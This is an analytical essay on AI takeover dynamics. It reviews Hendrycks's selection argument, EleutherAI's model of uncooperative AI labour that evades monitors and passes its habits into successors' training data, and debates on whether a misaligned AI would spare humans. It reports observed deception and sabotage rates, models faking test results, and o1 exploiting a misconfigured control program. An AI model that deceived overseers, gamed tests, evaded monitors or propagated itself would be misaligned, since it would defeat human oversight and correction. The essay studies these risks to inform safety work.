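- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs and give them different rules.
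- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse data and methods even when they train a model from scratch.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster. Customers buy more of some systems, and rival developers copy them.

Hendrycks expects the systems that spread most to be *selfish*, meaning that their behavior spreads them at the expense of others. They don't need to intend this, any more than a parasite does. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. A company is also more likely to keep an AI that is built into its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.

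As evidence, he points out that developers have repeatedly given up safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to interpret. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers had not predicted. This history shows that developers will accept opaque systems if they work better, but not that a deceptive system will outcompete an honest one of equal ability.

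One of Hendrycks's own examples counts against his argument. He uses web browsers to show that evolution can happen outside biology, and notes that Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it became known for being vulnerable to security threats. Customers can select for safety when they can see the difference. His argument works better for hidden faults, such as an AI that appears useful only because it tells its owner what the owner wants to hear.

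The argument also leaves open how much faster selfish systems would grow. If *q* is their share and their annual growth rate is higher by *d*, the share changes at a rate of *dq*(1 − *q*). With *d* at 0.05, a share of 1% rises by only 0.05 percentage points a year, while a share of 50% rises by 1.25 points. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could be extremely short, which would make *d* large, but he also thinks regulation, better-designed motives and unprecedented global coordination could weaken or stop the process.

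Selection can also happen inside an AI company. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, since this reduces human control. The AI may have done what its developers asked. Whether these losses of control build up depends on how much of this work AIs do and how much of it people catch.

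### A model of AI systems that build AI systems

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) tries to calculate this. David Johnston led the project and wrote the report with substantial help from AI systems. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools.

Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to successors. The model counts tasks, so a system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks adds to both the cooperative and uncooperative pools. The uncooperative share is a share of development work, not of the world's money or weapons.

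Four processes change the size of the pools:

- **Leakage:** people and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce uncooperative work. They might reward a new model for passing software tests, for instance, and teach it to fake the results.
- **Self-propagation:** uncooperative work produces more of itself. A system might slip examples into training data that give the next model its own habits.
- **Detection:** people and cooperative systems build monitors, while uncooperative systems develop ways to evade them. Monitoring also gets harder as AI systems become larger and more complex, even if none of them tries to hide anything.
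- **Fixing:** developers retrain models or block bad output once they know about a problem.

Carelessness in building successors tends to shrink the aligned share, because it can make a cooperative system's successor less cooperative but rarely makes an uncooperative system's successor helpful.

Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour and *h* the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Leakage is *L* for cooperative AI systems and *L*ₕ for people. The number *k* compares how well uncooperative and cooperative work propagate, so *k* = 1 means that they do equally well. Before any fixing, the amount of new uncooperative work is proportional to

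*G* = *L*(1 − *q*) + *L*ₕ*h* + *kq*

Developers fix a fraction *f* of this. A part *δ* of what they fix is lost, as when a filter deletes an answer, and the rest becomes cooperative work. Total production is then

*F* = (1 − *q*) + *h* + *kq* − *δfG*

and the uncooperative share changes according to

d*q*/d*σ* = *γ*[(1 − *f*)*G*/*F* − *q*]

The first term in the brackets is the uncooperative fraction of newly produced labour. If this fraction is higher than the present share, the share rises. The constant *γ*, which is 1.75 in the model, describes how quickly new systems replace old ones.

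The symbol *σ* replaces calendar time. It rises by one each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, which takes around seven months at EleutherAI's central estimate. Fast and slow takeoffs therefore follow the same path but reach each point on it at different dates. In the race between developers discussed earlier, by contrast, the speed of progress determined whether a short lead was decisive.

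### The calculation with most of the parts removed

The result is easier to understand in a simplified version of the model, where both kinds of work propagate equally well, people no longer contribute any labour, fixing destroys no work, and developers always fix the same fraction *f*. Only the first of these assumptions holds in the published model's central estimate.

Suppose 5 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, leakage is 10% and *f* is 30%. The 95 cooperative units produce 9.5 uncooperative units, and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves. Developers fix 30% of these 14.5 units, which leaves about 10. If the new systems completely replace the old ones, the uncooperative share doubles from 5% to 10% in one generation. It then rises to 13%, 15% and 17% over the next three generations, and levels off at 19%.

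It stops rising when each generation produces the same share as the one before, that is, when

*q* = (1 − *f*)[*L*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 − *f*)*L* / (*f* + *L* − *fL*)

| Fraction fixed, *f* | Final share if leakage is 5% | Final share if leakage is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% |

The result in the first row occurs because leakage runs only one way. If nobody fixes anything, every generation permanently loses some cooperative work, so even a tiny amount of leakage eventually brings the uncooperative share to 100%. This happens even though uncooperative systems spread no faster than cooperative ones. Under the growth formula alone, equal growth would keep the share constant.

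The equation gives the same final share whatever the starting share. With 30% fixed and 10% leakage, worlds that start with 1% and 40% uncooperative labour both end up with 19%. A high aligned share today is therefore weak evidence about the later share, unless people also know how much leaks and how much they fix.

### What EleutherAI found

The published model starts from data on how often current systems misbehave. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8% of monitored traffic for an older model and 1.6% for a newer one. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in about 2 to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI takes 2.5% as the observed rate and assumes that developers observe about half of all misbehaviour, so it starts the model with a true misbehaviour share of 5%.

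It also estimates that developers have fixed a little over half of the uncooperative work they observe, or 28% of all uncooperative work. EleutherAI calculates leakage at 6.2%, the amount that would produce today's misbehaviour despite those fixes. Human labour starts out five times as large as AI labour.

If nothing else changes, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share reaches 10% roughly 1.4 years after that, then rises slowly and levels off near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

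The simplified formula gives only 14% for the same leakage when *f* is held at 28%. Most of the difference comes from detection, because *f* falls as the uncooperative share rises and more labour goes into evading monitors and less into building them. At an uncooperative share of 25%, the published equations give an *f* of about 19%.

Any one of the following changes would be enough to keep the long-run share below 10%:

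| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work | About 30% weaker than that of cooperative work |
| Monitoring | About 3 times as much, or 3 times as effective |
| Fixing of known problems | About 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI expects the first two to depend mostly on how the world turns out to work, while developers could choose to put resources into the other two. But even extremely fast repairs leave the uncooperative share at about 8%, because developers can't fix a problem they haven't found. Reducing leakage from human developers makes no lasting difference, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

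To allow for uncertainty, EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of parameter values. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of these runs. That figure depends on which values the researchers considered plausible and how they weighted them, so it isn't a 35% chance of safety.

### How a model of shares can produce all or nothing

In the central estimate, *k* is exactly 1, but the outcome is very sensitive to small increases in *k*. Solving the published equations with every other value unchanged, the uncooperative share levels off at about 35% if uncooperative work propagates 3% better than cooperative work, but rises to 100% if it propagates 4% better.

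This is again because *f* falls. At a share of 25%, developers fix about 19% of uncooperative work, enough to balance leakage if *k* is 1. At a share of 50%, they fix only about 11%, so fixing does less to limit each further increase. With an advantage of 4%, the share never reaches a level where fixing can hold it steady, and near 100% there is almost nobody left to build monitors.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short introduction to the model, also warns that small changes to the central estimate can lead to a full takeover. So people can describe the world entirely in shares and still expect one of two different endings. The aligned share would be 95% at the start in both cases, so someone who asks whether alignment will succeed would also want to know which side of the tipping point the world is on.

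Hendrycks's argument also matters most here. He expects uncooperative systems to spread better than cooperative ones, while EleutherAI leaves the question open and tries values of *k* from 0.85 to 1.35. In the model, even a small advantage would matter. An advantage of 4% would be extremely hard to measure, and it lies well inside the range EleutherAI considers plausible.

However, the tipping point should not be taken literally, because EleutherAI designed the model for a world in which cooperative labour far outweighs uncooperative labour, and considers it less informative when the uncooperative share is above 10%. At 50%, uncooperative systems might openly fight the others instead of just hiding from monitors, and cooperative systems might lack the capacity to suppress so much bad work. But a company that saw half of its AI labour misbehave would presumably stop and spend its money on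 safety, and the model leaves out this response. The model gives a reason to expect that control could unravel once it starts to weaken, but it is little help in predicting whether the uncooperative share would end at 60% or 100%.

### Weak points in the model

Leakage and self-propagation, the two numbers that matter most, are also among the hardest to measure. EleutherAI chose *k* = 1 partly because of momentum, since new training methods inherit a great deal from old ones whoever uses them, and partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption, but it describes neither reason as decisive. Johnston puts little weight on the results as predictions because he considers leakage and self-propagation so poorly known.

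The model also treats all the misbehaviour that companies observe today as self-propagating, although hardly any of it is. A chatbot's lie about finishing a task, for example, does not make its successor more likely to lie. EleutherAI expects this to change as AI systems do more of the work of training new ones, so it builds propagation into the model from the start. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5% instead of 25%, which would mean a fairly safe world rather than a high-risk one.

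Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It keeps self-propagation constant, but uncooperative systems might discover a new way to spread and exploit it until someone blocks it. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the fluctuations were. Periods of good luck add too little safety to make up for the permanent damage that periods of bad luck can do. Some behaviour in the uncooperative pool may also spread better than the rest. It would gradually crowd out the rest, making the pool as a whole better at spreading.

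Leakage might not be constant either. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, one model is fairly cooperative and its successor is almost completely misaligned. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 90%. Monitoring and fixing would then both have to become 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. A company that had planned for leakage of 6% would be far from prepared.

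### Would anyone notice?

Companies can't observe the true uncooperative share, only the part that their monitors catch. In EleutherAI's runs, this part still gave some indication of how a run would end. When AI labour has just caught up with human labour, 60% of runs end well if observed misbehaviour is no higher than it is today, compared with 29% if it is higher. By the time AI labour is five times as large as human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%.

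Observed misbehaviour remains a useful signal because new uncooperative systems have to do some work before they can develop better ways to hide, and monitors catch part of what they do in the meantime. But for every run that ended well, EleutherAI found one that ended badly in which observed misbehaviour never differed from the good run's by more than two percentage points. A clean record is encouraging, but it can't prove that a company is on a safe path.

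A harder case is a system that behaves well almost all the time and waits for a rare chance to gain a lot of power with little risk. Counting tasks would assign it a tiny uncooperative share, although its one bad act could matter more than all the others combined. Johnston answers that watching for such a chance already counts as uncooperative, so a good enough audit would flag it. He also argues that a small minority of such systems would struggle to hold back research on monitoring, because sabotaging one project in 50 seldom prevents a discovery. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter. His answer depends on auditors recognising a system that is waiting, and such a system would try to prevent that.

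Johnston's main proposal for better measurement is to keep old models and audit them again with newer tools. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed some of it. Once new audits stop finding more, developers can estimate how much that model originally misbehaved, and from this how much leaks and how well it propagates. In the AI company Anthropic's reports on its models, newer audits tend to give the same model a worse score, and the scores for the older models had not yet levelled off.

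A worse score could also mean that the newer audit raises more false alarms. In reply to a reader, Johnston acknowledged that he had assumed it would not, and suggested comparing the individual verdicts of the old and new audits to separate real findings from mistakes. Even with perfect audits, the results would arrive late. If *k* changes from one generation of systems to the next, a precise estimate for last year's models may not show which side of the tipping point this year's models are on.

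## How much is a partial share worth?

Suppose people and aligned systems permanently control half of the world's resources. This outcome is half as good as controlling everything only if value grows in proportion to resources. Many people think the first small portion matters far more than the rest. On some moral views, nearly everything has to go right for the future to have much value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future humanity could realistically reach counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin flip between those two. The essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought about improving the futures in which humanity survives.

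### Three value curves

Let *s* be the aligned share of all the resources within reach, once the division has settled. If whatever the unaligned systems do is worth nothing, three simple curves give the value *v* of the outcome:

- **Proportional:** *v* = *s*
- **Levelling off:** *v* = ln(1 + 1000*s*) / ln(1001)
- **Threshold:** *v* = 0 if *s* is below 80%, and *v* = 1 otherwise

| Outcome | Proportional | Levelling off | Threshold |
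|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 1% | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| A certain 10% | 10% | 67% | 0% |
| A certain 50% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| A certain 70% | 70% | 95% | 0% |
| A certain 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| A coin flip for everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If value is proportional to the share, a certain half and the coin flip are equally good. If value levels off, the certain half is far better, and even a certain 3% is about as good as the flip. With the threshold, a certain half is worthless, so the flip is the only sensible choice.

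The two forecasters described earlier both had an expected share of 65%. One gave a 50% chance to a lasting 70/30 world and a 30% chance to full success, while the other expected everything or nothing. If value is proportional to share, the two forecasts are worth the same. If value levels off, the first is worth 77%, and with the threshold it is worth 30%. The second is worth 65% in every case. Expected share is therefore enough to compare two policies only for someone who values shares proportionally.

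### Proportional value

The usual reason for the proportional curve is the *total view* in population ethics, according to which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Twice the resources can support twice as many good lives, so they are worth twice as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. On the total view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

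This can make a wonderful world sound empty. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse calls this a possible "missing mood" in his own approach. A future could be worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one and still contain far more joy and freedom than people have ever had.

Proportional value also leads to gambles that few people would accept. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples is a choice between a guaranteed good future confined to the solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The proportional curve strongly favours the gamble.

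Even if this is right, the value of the future depends on how well resources are used as well as on the aligned share. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses probably create far more value per unit than typical ones. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what future minds could feel, but the conclusion doesn't require much. If people hold 70% of all resources and use them a tenth as well as possible, the result is worth 7% of the best possible outcome.

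MacAskill's estimates are in this range. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10%. A commenter in the discussion thread replied that if the best futures are hard to reach, it might make more sense to aim for a very good one that is easier to reach and keep. On the proportional curve, that advice is right only if the improvement is large compared with the expected value of a small chance at something vastly better.

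### Value that levels off early

When most people worry about AI, they are thinking about whether they, their families and their societies will live well, not about galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with peace, continuing science and a restored natural world. As an illustration, they value this future at 0.8 on views where value levels off and 0.0001 on a view where it doesn't.

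Someone who agrees with the 0.8 could accept a very small aligned share. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes people who need only their own "neck of the woods" to go well and the rest of the future to contain nothing morally repugnant. The second condition matters a great deal if a misaligned AI holds the other 99%, because these people could accept galaxies full of paperclips but not galaxies full of suffering workers.

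Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few plausible views are this easy to satisfy. Suppose value levels off for the universe as a whole, and the universe already contains many other civilisations. Humanity then adds only a little to a huge total, and a small piece of any smooth curve is almost a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, for example, going from a million units of value to a million and one adds almost the same as the next unit does. So someone who holds this view should treat humanity's part of the value as proportional.

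To avoid this, the levelling off has to apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this version too, but their argument covers only views that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, and a parent can want her children to survive without holding such a view.

### Where a threshold could come from

Moorhouse and MacAskill often speak of a "mostly-great future", one worth at least half as much as the best one. The term is only a label, since they regard a rise from 10% to 20% as exactly as valuable as a rise from 45% to 55%. Their view therefore lacks the threshold curve's jump at 80%.

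The change in value is closer to a jump if the values of good and bad things level off separately. Suppose one star system of happy people brings the value of good things halfway to its limit, and one star system of misery does the same for bad things. A civilisation that fills every reachable star system with happy people, except for one filled with misery, then gets nearly the full value of the good but loses at least half of that value because of the bad. On this view, the threshold is far above 80%, and it depends on how much misery there is rather than who owns the resources. Unaligned systems could hold 30% of resources without doing much harm if they made only paperclips, but even a billionth could be disastrous if they used it to make suffering minds.

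A good future might also need several things at once, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model in which value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product of five averages only about 0.03. A world that scores 0.8 on all five is worth 0.33. The model leaves out factors that could fall below zero, and including them would lower the average.

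People can also prefer the coin flip because they expect misaligned systems to take the "certain" half from them later. This prediction about whether the division will last is separate from how much they value half the resources, so someone for whom value rises in proportion to resources or levels off early could share it.

### Not knowing which curve is right

Someone unsure which view is right might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which most likely leads to the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious option, which risks a terrible future for a good chance of the best one. The table uses their probabilities and the values from their illustration, with the terrible future treated as the worst feasible one.

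| View of value | Cautious: 5% best, 90% common-sense utopia, 5% extinction | Ambitious: 70% best, 20% extinction, 10% worst |
|---|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Equal average of the three | 0.53 | −333 |

The average favours caution because a view with no limit on badness dominates it. This result depends on the optional assumption that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view. One could instead assume that the worst future is equally bad on the two views with no limit on badness. The best future then counts 10,000 times as much on the first view as on the other two. The averages become about 167 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the ambitious one, so the ambitious option is now favoured.

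### When different people want different things

Trade can make a share worth more than the curves indicate. In Forethought's example, one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, each gets very close to the best future by its own standards. The bargain may also settle the size of each group's share, but the main benefit comes from each group giving up things it values very little.

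Two sides have much less to gain from trade when both have proportional values. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't do much better than each keeping its own galaxies. A group that wants bliss and a group that wants wisdom might agree to create minds with both, but Forethought expects such combinations to be rare when each side has one very specific best use of resources in mind. Carrying out threats could also destroy much of the value, especially on views that give suffering extra weight.

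A misaligned AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has proportional values, while people who mainly want to live well don't. In theory, this difference makes them good trading partners. Whether the AI has any reason to trade, or to leave people anything, is a separate dispute.

### Would a misaligned AI leave people a little?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI completely indifferent to people. It would want energy for its own projects, and it could get some from Earth's plants and animals and far more from the Sun. Enclosing the Sun to collect its light would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched the planet. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to monitor them forever.

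Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should say how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since he thinks keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a tiny wish to keep people alive would outweigh it. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods that most people doubt exist.

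In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth its sunlight, which is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and nobody can count on Arnault to send them $77 just because he is rich. Yudkowsky's claim is a narrow reply to people who say the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth. He argues that this size won't protect Earth unless the AI also cares about sparing it.

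His figure probably overstates how much an AI that expects to settle other galaxies would give up, because the sunlight from one star would be a tiny share of its resources. It would lose more from delay, as Christiano says. The smaller figure doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI with no interest in people would not give up even that much for them.

Trade would not necessarily give an AI a reason to leave people a share of resources. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer kept because their work was worth less than their feed. Trade would protect people only if they could produce more with their sunlight than the AI's machines could.

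Yudkowsky also has to show that some AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that if an AI settled in the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the target in a hacking test failed to start, o1 found a misconfigured control program and used it to launch a new copy of the target that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence about what a persistent system would refuse to give up.

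### How much caring is enough?

The remaining question is whether a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly. In some rough notes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because of its own preferences or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance of a sufficient motive. He still guesses that the chance of human extinction after a takeover is about 25%, partly because killing people might help the AI win.

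A commenter objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. In the same way, an AI that values humanity a hundredth as much as one galaxy of paperclips won't give up 20 galaxies for it, even if 20 galaxies are only a billionth of the 20 billion available.

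Greenblatt answered that he had meant a willingness to actually give up a billionth of all resources. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even people who want to do the most good would probably not kill everyone on another planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter found it natural for humans but not for AI systems trained by reward. They disagree about how much an AI would value additional resources as it gains more. It would lose little by sparing people if the last billionth of its resources added almost nothing to its aims, but not if it had a single aim and valued resources in proportion to their amount.

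Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He suspects it would then build copies improved to suit its taste rather than leave the original humans alone. A strange motive like this could be as harmful as indifference, and Christiano agrees that an AI's tiny preferences might also lead it to kill people.

Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that owns everything would lose almost nothing by delaying, but a few days' delay could decide a war between equals. Having several misaligned systems could therefore make people less safe. Soares expects one system to win quickly, so he worries less about such wars. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%.

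How much this dispute matters depends on how value changes with the share of resources people get. Soares says he doesn't want to argue confidently that people won't get a small future on a spare asteroid, because that future matters so little next to the rest of the universe. That is reasonable if value is proportional to the share. A commenter replied that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that Soares shouldn't tell them they will die if he means only that they will lose the galaxies. Soares answered that he does expect them to die, and that most people would realize on reflection that they care about more than their own family and friends.

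The levelling-off curve in the first table can't settle this. On that curve, 1% of resources is worth 35% of the full value, but a billionth is worth only about one seven-millionth. Someone would care about being left the Earth only if their values level off at the scale of a planet, as the common-sense utopia's 0.8 implies. Even then, people who live on Earth only because an AI allows it may have much less freedom than that utopia describes.

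### Is the unaligned part worth nothing?

The three curves assumed that resources steered by unaligned AI have no value. Christiano questioned this in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). If value is proportional, the assumption is easy to relax. Let *a* be the value per unit of what aligned systems and people do with their resources, and *u* the value per unit of what unaligned systems do. The future is then worth

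*as* + *u*(1 − *s*)

If *a* is 1 and the aligned share is 70%, the result is 70% when *u* is 0, 76% when *u* is 0.2 and 40% when *u* is −1. Moving one percentage point of resources from unaligned to aligned control adds *a* − *u* percentage points of value.

The value of *u* could be positive, because almost any ambitious AI would have to acquire knowledge, build complex systems and solve engineering problems, and some people consider these things good in themselves. Forethought doubts that such by-products would amount to much. Someone who loves books for their own sake will own more than someone who only needs the information. An AI might also create workers with bad lives because they were useful, which would make *u* negative. *Better Futures* says little about futures worse than extinction, but Moorhouse explained in the discussion thread that this was to keep the argument focused, and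 that he doesn't consider such futures very unlikely.

The AI systems might also have good values of their own. Forethought compares three possibilities for what would happen if different beings reflected under good conditions:

1. Hardly anyone ends up with the same values as anyone else.
2. Humans mostly agree with one another, but AI systems and aliens don't agree with them.
3. Many humans, AI systems and aliens agree.

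People who speak of the aligned share often assume the second possibility. Forethought finds it less plausible than the other two, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same very specific best future. If the first possibility is right, *a* is low for any particular person, since most aligned resources would serve other people's ideals. If the third is right, *u* could be fairly high. In both cases, *a* − *u* is smaller than it appears. The third possibility gives little reason to expect a high *u* from a paperclip maximizer, though, because an AI with a fixed goal would not change it after reflection.

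In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI may be empty of what matters even if it contains nothing offensive. Moorhouse contrasts this with the idea of a "worthy successor", on which a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps including who is in charge. Someone who accepts this idea could highly value some worlds where the aligned share is zero. But if she also cares about the people alive now, she still has to ask whether the successor would let them live.

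## What do the two framings say about a world of many AI systems and many owners?

The aligned share adds together everything that people and their systems control, as if all people wanted the same thing. Compare two worlds in which aligned systems use 100% of AI compute. In one, a single ruler owns every system, and in the other, a billion households own about equal amounts. No system in either world disobeys its owner, so the share framing and the success-or-failure framing both rate the two worlds as equal, even though most people would care a great deal about which one they lived in.

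### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish *direct alignment*, whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including costs it imposes on outsiders. If a factory's AI saves money by dumping waste in a river, it may be perfectly aligned with the factory's owner but not with the people downstream. Better engineering can't fix this, because the AI already does what the owner wants. They therefore look to governance, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones that apply directly to AI systems.

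The share framing can record who owns what if it keeps the individual shares instead of only their sum. One way to summarise them is the effective number of owners,

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

where *s*ᵢ is owner *i*'s fraction of the total. The result is 1 for the ruler's world and a billion for the world of equal households. If one company holds half of everything and a thousand people divide the rest equally, it is about 4, far closer to the ruler's world than the number of owners suggests.

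This figure doesn't show whether the owners' goals are compatible. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals on a particular issue. The agents can be people or AI systems, and a conflict counts for more if both care about the issue. In one example, a shop's recommendation system helps a customer order groceries quickly, but also tempts her into late-night purchases she regrets. Using conflict levels chosen for illustration, the researchers calculate that misalignment among the customer, the shop and the system is 0.09 for food and 0.42 for household goods.

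A low conflict score doesn't always mean a good outcome, because the model gives every agent equal weight regardless of its power. Suppose 100 people share a world with 900 AI systems. If one ruler owns all the systems and the other 99 people are united against him, two agents picked at random are in conflict about 18% of the time. If ownership is widely spread and the 1,000 agents split into two hostile camps of 500, the figure is 50%. The ruler's world has the lower score mainly because he owns most of its agents.

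Success at direct alignment could make the ruler's world easier to reach. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and these people can refuse orders. Perfectly obedient AI soldiers would remove this limit. Strikes and boycotts would also lose their force if the ruler no longer needed anyone's labour or money. Governments have broken up powerful companies before, but they did so while the public could still put pressure on them.

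Competition between the United States and China may prevent any one group from controlling everything, though each country could still concentrate power at home. When developers publish their models, other people can run copies. This spreads the ability to use AI more than it spreads power, since few people have the chips and capital to run a model on a large scale.

### When every system obeys

People could also lose influence without any ruler gaining it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines companies buying software that helps managers make decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods, so nobody can show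 in court that consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that this "production web" is working against their survival, they depend on it and can't stop it. It eventually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which its machines don't need.

Critch then varies the story so that engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate too instead of falling behind, but the ending is the same. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The person in front may change and someone may wander off, but the group still gets there. Sometimes it's easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, he thinks correcting or shutting down a single AI system may not be enough, and people may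 also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all the systems.

The systems in this story may not be aligned at all. If a company's AI served the shareholders, they would receive the profits however automated the company became, and they could tell the AI to secure food and water if either ran short. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about where the process was leading. On this view, the production web is an ordinary failure of direct alignment, repeated in many companies.

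A defender of the story can reply that each board approves the loss of control in small steps. Regular meetings with the AI keep it close to the board's wishes, but they slow the company down. The board cancels some meetings to keep up with competitors, even after the AI warns that it will understand the board less well. Every board would like all the companies to slow down together, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

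This disagreement is partly about whether "aligned" is a yes-or-no term. If a system keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants, the critic calls it misaligned, while the defender calls it slightly less aligned than before and worries that slight losses add up. If each change to a company's routines preserved 99.99% of its loyalty to the board, and nobody corrected the losses, only about 37% would be left after 10,000 changes.

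The other part is the strength of the competitive pressure. A group that spends something on human needs grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything, but the difference may be small. If everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests 95%, that group's share falls by only about 31% by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Governments could also step in. A handful of states control much of the world economy, and they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their own AI advisers warned them honestly, they would have the motive and the means to stop the process.

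This makes Critch's ending hard to reach unless direct alignment fails badly in some company or government. Two governments might still race each other despite knowing the danger, or trust loyal advisers who misjudge how a rival will respond to a threat. Critch has remained very worried, and Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

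### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people to function. AI could remove that dependence.

About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI systems do the work, most income will go to whoever controls them, and companies will have less reason to make what everyone else needs. Owning capital may not protect people for long. In England, entrepreneurs overtook the landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution.

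**Culture.** Harmful ideas used to need human believers, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now create and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about it online, and their accounts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

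Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate them and listen to them. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position.

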